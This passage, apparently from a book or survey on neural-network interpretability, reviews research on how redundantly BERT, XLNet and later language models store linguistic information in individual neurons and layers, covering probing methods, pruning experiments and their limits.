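The paper doesn't report how well 792 neurons chosen at random would have done. Later work on image models suggests that random neurons could be hard to outperform. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that classifiers trained on a random 20% of the neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image network, came within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole layer, when tested on a standard set of small photographs. The same held for other architectures and tasks as long as the random subset was above a certain size. If random subsets of BERT's neurons do as well as the 792, the clustering adds little to the explanation, and the accuracy only shows that the information is spread widely.

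All these experiments discard neurons from the input of a classifier, after BERT has computed them, so they do not show that BERT could run without 85% of its neurons. Dalvi and colleagues cite other work that removed parts of the network itself. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) and Voita and others (2019) removed attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), and Fan and others (2020) removed whole layers. In each case performance fell only marginally. This is better evidence that the running model has spare capacity, though it concerns heads and layers, not individual neurons.

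### The smallest set of neurons for each task

To measure task-specific redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues used Linguistic Correlation Analysis to rank all 9,984 neurons for each task. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons with which a new classifier could reach at least 97% of the full classifier's score.

| Task | BERT: score with all neurons | BERT: smallest set | BERT: score with that set | XLNet: smallest set |
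|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 290 | 94.3 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 92.2 | 330 | 90.8 | 290 |
| CCG supertags | 89.9 | 330 | 88.7 | 690 |
| Chunking | 94.4 | 750 | 93.8 | 660 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6 | 30 | 88.4 | 70 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 86.3 | 190 | 85.0 | 170 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 81.7 | 30 | 81.8 | 90 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 90.3 | 40 | 89.1 | 20 |
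| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.2 | 10 | 90.8 | 20 |
| Inference, small data set (RTE) | 69.7 | 320 | 68.6 | 400 |
| Degree of similarity (STS-B) | 89.6 | 290 | 88.3 | 300 |

The claim that at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any task is based on the largest set in the table, the 750 neurons (7.5%) for chunking in BERT. Dalvi and colleagues say these redundant neurons can be removed without losing performance, but their threshold allows some loss. On part-of-speech tagging, the BERT classifier's word error rate rose by about a third, from 4.3% to 5.7%.

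They also suggest that more complex tasks need more neurons, but the word-labelling results for BERT don't show this clearly. CCG supertagging, with 1,272 labels, needed as many neurons as semantic tagging, with 73, and fewer than half as many as chunking, with 22.

Fine-tuning probably explains much of why some GLUE tasks needed so few neurons. A linear classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates by computing a single number, and fine-tuning trained the whole network to make that number easy to read from the classification token. It is therefore unsurprising that ten neurons were enough afterwards, and we can infer little from this about how the pretrained model stored information about questions. The word-labelling tasks had many more labels and no fine-tuning, so the contrast between 10 neurons and 290 doesn't show that sentence-level knowledge is stored more compactly than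 grammar.

Some of the differences may also be noise. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so one example changes the score by about 0.4 points, and the standard error of a 70% score is nearly 3 points. A search for the smallest set of neurons that keeps 97% of the score can therefore easily stop at 50 or at 300 by chance. Dalvi and colleagues selected 30 neurons for RTE in BERT using a different procedure, described below.

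### Redundant layers and a faster classifier

Dalvi and colleagues also compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of words, whatever axes each layer uses. Neighbouring layers were the most similar, except for the last two. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that the last layer differs because it adapts to the training objective, which for BERT is to predict the hidden words.

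Similar layers need not be equally useful for a task, so the paper also counted how many single layers came within 1% of a classifier trained on all thirteen. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, eleven did, everything from layer 2 upwards. On the GLUE tasks only the higher layers came that close, and on RTE none did. The embedding layer was useless for GLUE, scoring 50.9% on film reviews, where there are two possible answers. The classification token starts with the same vector whatever the text is, and can only collect information about the sentence through attention in the layers above.

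From these measurements they built a procedure for making classifiers cheaper:

1. Find the lowest layer whose own classifier comes within 1% of the classifier on all layers, and run the model only up to that layer.
2. Cluster the neurons in the layers so far, and keep one per cluster.
3. Rank the remaining neurons by Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that loses no more than another 1%.

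For part-of-speech tagging, the first step kept only BERT's embedding layer and two transformer layers, which cut the neurons from 9,984 to 2,304 and the weights needed to run the model from 110 million to 37 million. The other steps cut the neurons to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. Averaged over the four word-labelling tasks, the procedure kept 425 neurons and needed about five of BERT's thirteen layers. On the GLUE tasks, it kept about 90 neurons but needed nearly twelve layers.

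Running fewer layers, the first step, made BERT 2.8 times faster on word labelling and XLNet 6.2 times faster. On GLUE, which needed most of the layers, BERT was 1.1 times faster and XLNet 1.6 times. Discarding neurons in the second and third steps speeds up only the final classifier (its running time fell from 50 to 10 seconds in one test), because the model still has to compute all the neurons in the layers that it runs.

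Dalvi and colleagues suggest that future models could be shaped like a pyramid, with wide lower layers and narrow upper ones, because the sentence-level tasks needed many layers but few neurons. This suggestion is based on fine-tuned models, so it may hold for a network meant for one classification task. But a pretrained language model has to predict words from its last layer, and no experiment in the paper tests how narrow that layer could be.

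### Why networks might store things more than once

Dalvi and colleagues attribute general redundancy to overparameterisation (the models have more weights than they need) and to training choices that make different parts of the network learn similar things. Overparameterisation alone doesn't explain why neurons duplicate each other, since spare neurons could just as well encode something new or nothing.

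Dropout, a training method that sets a random share of activations to zero at every step, encourages a network to spread information across neurons. If the share is 10%, a property held in one neuron is missing 10% of the time, but a property held in two neurons is missing from both only 1% of the time. Sajjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiwei Li and others (2016) on GloVe, a method that assigns each word one fixed vector. The vectors had specialised neurons that tracked how common a word is when trained without dropout, and the same information was more redundant when dropout was used. This makes dropout a plausible cause of redundancy in BERT, but GloVe is a far simpler model, and the experiment doesn't measure how much dropout contributes in BERT.

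A transformer can also look redundant without learning any copies, because of the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the vector that it received, so most of a coordinate's value at layer 6 is still there at layer 7. Suppose that every layer adds an independent random amount, of the same typical size, to a coordinate. After ℓ layers the coordinate is the sum of ℓ such amounts. At a later layer m it is the sum of m amounts, of which the first ℓ are the same. The correlation between the two values is

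r = √(ℓ/m)

This gives 0.93 for layers 6 and 7 and 0.71 for layers 6 and 12. These neurons are redundant by the clustering criterion, even though every layer has added something entirely new.

In this idealised network, a threshold of 0.7 would put all thirteen copies of each coordinate into one cluster. Keeping one neuron from each cluster would leave 768 neurons and discard 92%. On the word-labelling tasks, Dalvi and colleagues were left with 792 neurons in BERT and 830 in XLNet. These similar counts suggest that much of the general redundancy they measured comes from the residual stream carrying each coordinate forward. This remains a conjecture, because they report which layers the neurons in a cluster came from but not which coordinates, and because the amounts that real layers add are neither independent nor equal in size.

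The conjecture would change one of their recommendations. At a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. They concluded that it is better to compress a model's layers than to use fewer of them. But if the clusters mostly join the same coordinate in neighbouring layers, each layer contains little duplication, and narrowing it would lose information.

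Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, examine the same mechanism in sixteen recent language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and models of the Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2 families. They use CKA, as Dalvi and colleagues did for layers, and combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number:

D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

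L is the number of layers and ρ(k) is the average similarity of layers k apart. D is L if all layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. For a network whose layers add unrelated updates of the same kind, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth and 1.94 for 32 layers.

Fifteen of the sixteen models scored even lower than this formula gives, mainly because the updates of different layers resemble one another. But Gahtan and colleagues also measured models with random weights, which scored about the same as trained ones. For OLMo-2-7B, D divided by L was 0.037 after training and 0.036 with random weights. So high similarity between layers is mostly a consequence of the architecture, and isn't by itself evidence that training has produced redundant layers. Their measure compares whole layers and ignores rotations, so it doesn't show how much individual neurons duplicate one another.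 Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject the inference that similar layers are wasted, and their results weaken it.

### Redundancy in models of 2025 and 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiments is work on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that a model produces for a whole text, so that software can search, sort or classify texts by comparing their vectors. Many embedding models are now fine-tuned large language models that take a task instruction along with the text.

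Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened text embeddings and trained classifiers on the remaining numbers. For gte-Qwen2, which produces 3,584 numbers per text, eight worked almost as well as all of them for tasks such as sentiment classification. Keeping a random few worked about as well as keeping the first few. Finding relevant documents for a query required more numbers. With 512, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points, and performance fell steadily as the embeddings got shorter.

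Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also stored each number less precisely. Shrinking Qwen3-Embedding-8B's vectors to 1/1024 of their original size lowered its classification score only from 89.51 to 88.62. With about the same reduction, gte-Qwen2 kept 52.1% of its score in document search. The pattern from BERT persists in much larger models, but it depends on the task. Choosing between a few labels takes very little of a vector, much less than telling thousands of documents apart.

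The reason so many dimensions are expendable is less clear. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed a random half of the dimensions from the embeddings of six models and lost less than 10% of the performance on search and classification tasks. If correlations between dimensions were the reason, embeddings with weaker correlations should lose more performance when shortened. To test this, they trained two models in a way that reduced the correlations. The full embeddings improved, but the shortened ones retained about the same share of full performance as before.

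Takeshita and colleagues propose a different explanation, which is that a random half of the dimensions contains helpful and harmful ones in similar proportions, so the effects of removing them roughly cancel. When they removed dimensions one at a time, many removals improved the results, including 430 out of 1,024 in one model, E5-large, on a standard benchmark. But the individual effects are minute. E5-large's scores after removing any one dimension all lay between about 0.714 and 0.715, so many of the "harmful" dimensions may be neutral. When they shortened the vectors from which language models predict the next word, performance again fell little on some tasks, but it fell much more on others.

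Gahtan and colleagues cite studies that found 25–50% of the layers in large language models could be removed. In *No Free Swap* (2026), however, removing one of three similar layers from GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 5.1 to 6.5%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% total from removing each one separately. Removing a layer can therefore do more damage once others are gone, so counting the layers that can be removed individually overstates how many can be removed together.

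Which layers seem dispensable also depends on how researchers look for them. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) shows that the data and criterion an algorithm uses to choose layers for removal affect which ones it picks, and concludes that layer redundancy is not a fixed property of a network. Dalvi and colleagues had recommended pruning BERT's upper layers heavily and preserving the lower ones, but *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) finds nearly the reverse for predicting text. When layers were removed one at a time from models such as the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the first few were indispensable, but after those, removing a layer did more damage the deeper it was. The two results measure different things, since a layer that a part-of-speech classifier doesn't need may still be essential for choosing the next word.

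Few of these studies show that a model holds the same information in several neurons and uses them as backups. One example is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which searched the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B for groups that work together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model prefer words that begin with a vowel after "an". Setting all six to zero changed the model's predictions drastically in most cases. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", its top choice went from "essential" to "crucial".

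Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect on the predictions, which got worse only when several were removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". They also kept these six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts, and set the other MLP neurons in the same six layers to zero. Most predictions after "an" barely changed, although this left only ten of the layers' 86,016 MLP neurons. Because these tests change the running model, they show that the neurons compensate for one another in the model's own computation, which the BERT experiments could not show. Groups like this account for a minority of what the model does. In tests on new text, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer in this way for 10.3% of the prompts.

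## 2020 to 2021: which linguistic properties sit in few neurons and which in many

The redundancy experiments measured how many neurons a classifier can lose, but not which labels the remaining neurons help predict. In a companion study, also from 2020, Durrani and colleagues in the Qatar group examined this by applying Linguistic Correlation Analysis to four pretrained models: ELMo, Transformer-ELMo, BERT-base and XLNet-base. ELMo, the oldest, is a bidirectional recurrent network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Transformer-ELMo replaces the recurrent layers with transformer layers and has seven layers of the same width.

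The probe took all of a model's layers as input at once and learned to predict part-of-speech tags, semantic tags, chunk labels or CCG supertags. It therefore weighted neurons from different layers against each other.

### Setting the penalties automatically

In the LSTM study, Dalvi and colleagues had chosen the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties by hand. Durrani and colleagues instead trained a probe for many pairs of strengths and scored each pair:

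score = 0.5 · (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 · (A_none − A_pen)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20% of neurons in its own ranking and all other activations are zero. A_bottom is the same for the lowest-ranked 20%. A_none is the accuracy of a probe with all the neurons and no penalty, and A_pen is the accuracy with all the neurons and the penalties under test. The first bracket rewards a ranking that separates useful neurons from useless ones, and the second subtracts the accuracy that the penalties cost. Here is how three made-up settings would score:

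| Penalties | Top 20% | Bottom 20% | Accuracy lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Medium | 90 | 17 | 1 | 36 |
| Very strong | 55 | 15 | 40 | 0 |

The medium setting resembles what happened for BERT on part-of-speech tagging, where the top 20% scored 90.2% and the bottom 20% scored 16.9%.

If two settings are equally accurate, the search picks the one that makes the neurons look more unequal, so it favors concentrated rankings. For BERT, it chose an L1 strength of 0.001 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.00001 for CCG supertagging. A weak L1 penalty lets the probe share weight among similar neurons, which can fill the top of the ranking with near-copies. The tasks may therefore differ in how many neurons they need partly because their penalties differ.

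### How many neurons each task needs

To find the smallest sufficient set of neurons, Durrani and colleagues first measured a probe's accuracy on all the neurons. They then trained a new probe on only the top 1% of the ranking and kept adding 1% until the new probe's accuracy came within 0.5 percentage points of the first's.

| | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
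| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Durrani and colleagues concluded that tasks about single words need fewer neurons than tasks about syntax. In BERT, a part-of-speech probe scored 95.86% with 400 neurons and 96.04% with all 9,984. A CCG probe scored 92.36% with 1,500 neurons, slightly above its 92.16% with all of them. The percentages of neurons they report can mislead because the models differ in size. CCG takes 33% of ELMo's neurons and only 15% of BERT's, but the ELMo set contains fewer neurons.

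These counts depend heavily on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Durrani and colleagues repeated the search with a tolerance of 2 points, and Dalvi and colleagues, in the redundancy paper, accepted any set that kept 97% of the full score. The results for BERT were:

| Task | Within 0.5 points | Within 2 points | 97% of full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 250 | 290 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 250 | 330 |
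| Chunking | 1,000 | 600 | 750 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 698 | 330 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with less training text, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, CCG goes from needing the most neurons of the four tasks to needing far fewer than chunking. Richer syntax takes more neurons only at some tolerances.

The counts are unstable because accuracy hardly changes once a probe has a few hundred neurons. Going from 698 to 1,500 neurons raised BERT's CCG accuracy by 0.63 points, so a tenth of a point corresponds to about 130 neurons. The 698 neurons scored 91.73% on the test data, already within 0.5 points of the full probe. Durrani and colleagues presumably chose the sets on separate development data, where the scores differ slightly.

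In their later journal article, *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) selected 5% of BERT's neurons for part-of-speech tagging, or about 500, even with a looser tolerance of 1 point. The group had earlier found 400 with the stricter tolerance, so these results are safer to read as "a few hundred neurons" than as exact numbers.

### Few neurons for "to", many for verb phrases

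The ranking also gives a separate list of neurons for each label, so Durrani and colleagues could count how many neurons each label used. In all four models, interjections and the word "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. Among the semantic tags, equating expressions such as "as tall as you" needed fewer than organisations. In chunking, particles inside a phrase needed few neurons and the first word of a verb phrase needed many.

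Their explanation is that function words and unambiguous words don't need context. This fits "to" well, because the Penn Treebank tag TO applies only to that word, so a few neurons that recognise it are enough. The months in the LSTM study were a similar case. Plural proper nouns are an open-ended list, and the probe has to distinguish them from singular names and ordinary plurals.

Interjections fit this explanation less well. Durrani and colleagues group them with the closed classes, but linguists usually count them as an open class, since speakers keep inventing new ones. They are also very rare in the Penn Treebank's newspaper text. This could matter because the probe's training objective adds up errors over all words, while its penalties apply equally to every weight. Using many weights for a rare label reduces the total error only slightly, so a low neuron count may mean that the probe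 never learned the label in detail. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because plural proper nouns are uncommon too.

The 2023 article found the same contrast in BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained differently and on more text. Determiners and numbers needed as few as ten neurons, while nouns and verbs needed many more. In multilingual BERT, the neuron counts for parts of speech were similar in English, German and French. To label the grammatical relation between two words, the probe needed far more neurons for German than for the other two languages. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to German word order, in which parts of a verb can be far apart.

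They also looked at individual top-ranked neurons. One in RoBERTa responded to superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest", and one in XLNet took negative values on people's names. The five words that most strongly activated a BERT neuron for years were 1897, 1918, 1901, 1920 and "Alam". These are selected examples, but they show that some coordinates of a transformer's hidden state are interpretable.

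### Which layers hold the neurons

In the 2020 study, the top neurons for part of speech and semantic tags came mostly from lower layers, and those for CCG came mostly from the final layers. In BERT, however, all layers contributed to each task, although the middle layers contributed most to semantic tagging and the last layers most to CCG. Almost none of XLNet's top neurons came from its embedding layer. The neurons for some individual labels were in similar layers in all four models. For example, those for foreign words were mainly in the last layers, and those for adjectives and locations were in the lowest.

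The 2023 article added a very simple task, predicting a word's suffix. The relevant neurons were concentrated in the first two layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers reassemble words that the tokeniser has split.

Most earlier work trained a separate probe on each layer and compared the scores. Durrani and colleagues argue that a single probe over all layers shows more clearly which layers encode a property. In their example, part-of-speech tagging in Transformer-ELMo, separate probes did best on layer 1 but almost as well on layers 2 and 3, while most of the neurons selected with the joint probe were in layer 1.

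The sharper differences between layers in the joint probe may be partly an effect of the method. Because of the residual stream, a neuron in layer 1 and the same coordinate in layer 2 carry much of the same information. A penalised probe trained on both may put most of its weight on the slightly better one, so the ranking separates layers that are nearly equivalent. The joint probe finds the most convenient copy of the information, but the near-equal scores of the separate probes suggest that the other layers have it too.

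### Is XLNet more focused or more redundant?

XLNet needed as many neurons as BERT for a whole task but far fewer for each label, which is possible only if BERT's labels share neurons. For example, if each of the 44 part-of-speech tags used 30 neurons from a set of 400, the average neuron would be used for 3.3 tags (1,320 / 400). If each tag used nine, the tags would need at most 396 neurons, so none would have to be shared. Durrani and colleagues concluded that XLNet's top neurons are mostly exclusive to one property, whereas BERT's are shared.

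The redundancy paper's figures from the same year, 92% for XLNet and 85% for BERT, differ only because they average over different tasks, so they do not show that XLNet is also the more redundant model. Even a real gap would not contradict the finding about focus, since a property that one neuron can predict may also have copies in others.

In their 2023 article, Durrani and colleagues compared the models more directly by training new probes on only the lowest-ranked neurons, to see how much information was left outside the top set. On part-of-speech tagging, probes on the bottom 5% of neurons reached 93.2% accuracy in BERT and 91.2% in XLNet. On semantic tagging, they reached 90.0% and 88.8%. On chunking, probes on the bottom 10% reached 91.6% in BERT and 92.4% in XLNet. By this test, both models are highly redundant, and neither is consistently more redundant than the other.

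The other half of the contrast, that BERT's labels share neurons and XLNet's do not, rests on the probes' weights. Differences in penalty strength can't explain this, at least for part-of-speech tagging, where the search chose the same strengths for both models, but the scale of the activations might. A neuron whose activation varies ten times as much needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so a probe incurs a smaller penalty for using it. Sajjad and colleagues report that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling all neurons to the same variance before ranking them. Without this step, differences in scale between the models' layers could affect which neurons rank highest.

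Sharing also does not show that neurons respond to unrelated things, because many part-of-speech tags are related. Four of them are kinds of noun, and a neuron that responds to nouns in general would appear on the lists of all four.

### A probe that works on any set of neurons

The probes so far had to be retrained for every new set of neurons, because the weights that suit 9,984 neurons don't suit 400 of them. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only once. For each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present for tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activations h of the words with that value. The probe then applies Bayes' rule:

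p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ p(v′) · N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′), summed in the denominator over all values v′

Here p(v) is how common the value is, μ_v is the list of average activations, and Σ_v is the matrix of variances and covariances. A Gaussian restricted to some of its dimensions is still a Gaussian, and its parameters are the matching entries of μ_v and Σ_v. Probing neurons 3 and 17 alone therefore requires only their two averages and a two-by-two block of the matrix, with no further training.

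This makes it possible to search for good sets directly. The search starts with the neuron that best predicts the attribute on held-out data, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most in combination with those already chosen, up to 50. The same search with ordinary probes would require training about 768 × 50 = 38,400 of them for every attribute.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran this search on 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. They measured the share of the uncertainty about an attribute that the chosen neurons remove:

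normalised mutual information = (H(V) − H(V | h)) / H(V)

H(V) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the activations, and H(V | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the nouns are singular and half plural, H(V) is 1 bit, and neurons that leave 0.7 bits of uncertainty score 0.3. They preferred this score to accuracy because accuracy can mislead. Their probe was right on 65% of Latin words, but always guessing the most common value also gets 65%.

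With two neurons, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 neurons, the difference was only 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that representing an attribute takes roughly 10 neurons in fastText and 35 in BERT. Sajjad and colleagues' survey gives fastText's figure as two, but two neurons captured only about half of the information available from 50, and only in some cases. In the Indic languages, however, BERT was more concentrated than fastText. Across languages, BERT also represented animacy, gender and number better than fastText when both had 50 neurons.

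The 35 neurons are compatible with the 400 that Durrani and colleagues found for BERT, because a single attribute such as tense has only a few values, while the part-of-speech probe had to separate 44 tags. Accuracy with 50 neurons was also about as high as with all 768.

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates sometimes fell when they added neurons. They reported the best value up to each point, which gives a lower bound on the information present. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later compared the Gaussian probe with a newer one on random sets of BERT neurons. The newer probe did better about half the time with 10 neurons and 99% of the time with 250. The Gaussian probe is therefore about as good as the newer one for the small sets that the estimate of 35 depends on, but worse for large ones.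 A linear probe like the one Dalvi and colleagues used did worse than the newer probe in at least 97% of the comparisons at every size.

### Neurons for word senses

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) scored neurons without a classifier. As Sajjad and colleagues describe the method, it treats each neuron's activation as a prediction of whether a sentence contains a given concept, and scores the neuron by its average precision. To calculate this, the sentences are sorted from highest to lowest activation, and the precision is averaged over the ranks where a sentence contains the concept. If the three sentences that contain the concept come first, second and fifth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87.

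A study of GPT and RoBERTa found neurons that distinguish different senses of the same word. These neurons were more common in the lower layers, while neurons for homographs, words that share a spelling but not a meaning, were spread over the network. Changing the values of a concept's neurons in GPT during text generation produced sentences about the chosen topic. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the neurons affect the model's output. However, the method scores each neuron separately, so it can't find a concept that only a combination of neurons represents.

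### Similar representations, different neurons

If the neurons that a probe picks out reflect how language must be represented, other models should have similar ones. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, tested this without any linguistic labels. They ran the same text through versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet and compared every layer with every other in several ways:

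- The neuron-level measure finds, for each neuron in one layer, the most strongly correlated neuron in the other layer, and averages these correlations.
- The mixed measure predicts each neuron in one layer from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other.
- The representation-level measures, among them CKA, compare whole layers.

Layers of the same model had similar individual neurons. Different models had very different individual neurons but fairly similar whole layers, and the mixed measure gave the highest similarities. So a neuron in BERT may have no counterpart in XLNet, but a combination of XLNet's neurons can often reconstruct it.

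A rotation of the axes would produce this pattern. The result therefore weakens the idea that a count such as 400 neurons reflects a structure that any good language model would have. It does not contradict Bau and colleagues, because their recurring neurons came from LSTMs that shared one architecture and had a privileged basis. Wu and colleagues point out that the models in different families were trained on different texts, which is a confound.

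### What fine-tuning changes

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, asked what happens to these neurons when a model learns a new task. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on GLUE tasks and then ranked the neurons again for part-of-speech tagging. The top 5% of neurons still gave between 94.7% and 96.0% accuracy in every case. The bottom 5% behaved very differently:

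| Accuracy from the bottom 5% of neurons | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| After sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 94.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| After inference between sentences (MNLI) | 93.9 | 84.8 | 41.1 |
| After whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 94.6 | 84.3 | 10.3 |

In RoBERTa and XLNet, fine-tuning removed grammatical information from many of the neurons that had carried it redundantly, so the information became less distributed. BERT hardly changed. When each layer was probed separately, BERT's accuracy stayed steady up to layer 9 for most tasks, while accuracy in RoBERTa and XLNet began to fall around layer 5. The top neurons in those two models also moved towards the lower layers.

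Durrani and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's neurons being shared between properties "and therefore more redundant". But sharing doesn't imply redundancy, because one neuron that serves three labels takes the place of three separate neurons and leaves no spares. Architecture can't explain the difference either, because RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and also learns by predicting hidden words.

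They also removed whole layers from the models. RoBERTa's accuracy on QNLI fell from 91.7% to 63.7% without its bottom six layers, but only to 90.0% without its top six. BERT's fell from 91.1% to 83.7% without the bottom six and 87.6% without the top six. This agrees with the idea that RoBERTa keeps its grammatical information in its lower layers, but the evidence is mixed, since XLNet lost no more than BERT on QNLI when its bottom layers were removed. Removing low layers also deprives the upper ones of the kind of input they were trained on, which could lower accuracy whatever information that input contains.

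Wu and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning makes the top layers less localised, which sounds like the opposite. Their score subtracts a representation-level similarity from the neuron-level similarity, so it falls when a layer's neurons lose their individual counterparts in other layers. The score does not measure grammar. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning replaces grammatical information in the upper layers with information about the new task, spread over many neurons.

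### How the field summed up its findings

Sajjad and colleagues drew these results together in a survey. Neurons capture linguistic knowledge ranging from word endings to syntactic relations. Simple properties tend to be in the lower layers, and those that depend on distant words in the middle and higher layers. The information is distributed and redundant, yet a small set of neurons is enough to predict any given concept, and some concepts need far fewer neurons than others. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi had written many of the underlying papers, so several of these points rest on the same ranking method.

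The survey also identified gaps in the research. The methods mostly ignored how neurons interact, and the labels came from linguists, whereas a model might divide up language differently. Few studies tested whether a model uses the neurons that a probe selects. There was no agreed benchmark, and different methods could select different neurons for the same concept. The survey used the word "polysemous" for neurons with several roles, but it treated them mainly as an obstacle to visualisation and did not explain why a network would have them.

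## 2019 to 2023: what neuron rankings from probes can and cannot show

Every neuron count for BERT and XLNet depends on a probe. When a probe labels words almost perfectly from 400 of BERT's neurons, we don't yet know whether the information it uses is grammatical, whether a different 400 would work as well, or whether BERT itself uses any of the 400. NLP researchers raised all three doubts between 2019 and 2023, and the Qatar group answered some of them.

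### Does the probe memorise words?

The baseline in the LSTM study, which gave each word its most frequent tag, had already shown that a probe could do well at part-of-speech tagging just by recognising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe learning that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging has three steps:

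1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often.
2. Relabel the text so that each word always has its random tag. If "walk" drew the tag for prepositions, it is a preposition wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels.

The labels are arbitrary, so the language model can't have learned them, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is then

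selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with its weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task but could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to use linear probes, as the Qatar group did, although the linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

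Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 0.6 points higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there. That could also explain why the top part-of-speech neurons in the rankings came mostly from the lower layers.

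Durrani and colleagues ran control tasks on their own probes. For BERT, selectivity was much higher with the selected neurons than with all 9,984. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the score on the control task:

| Task | Neurons selected | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, selected neurons | Control accuracy, all → selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 14.45 | 31.68 | 81.6 → 64.2 |
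| Semantic tags | 400 | 5.77 | 27.17 | 86.3 → 65.0 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 16.30 | 29.19 | 78.7 → 65.8 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 7.33 | 15.06 | 84.8 → 77.3 |

Durrani and colleagues concluded that the smaller probes memorise less and that their method selects neurons well. The table supports only the first conclusion. A part-of-speech probe on 400 neurons has 17,600 weights instead of 439,296, so it would memorise less whichever neurons it used. Hewitt and Liang gained seven points of selectivity just by limiting the rank of the weight matrix. Crediting the ranking would require the selectivity of 400 randomly chosen neurons, but Durrani and colleagues report it only for the full and selected sets. Gurnee and colleagues later studied MLP neurons with probes limited to a handful of neurons, which leaves little room to memorise.

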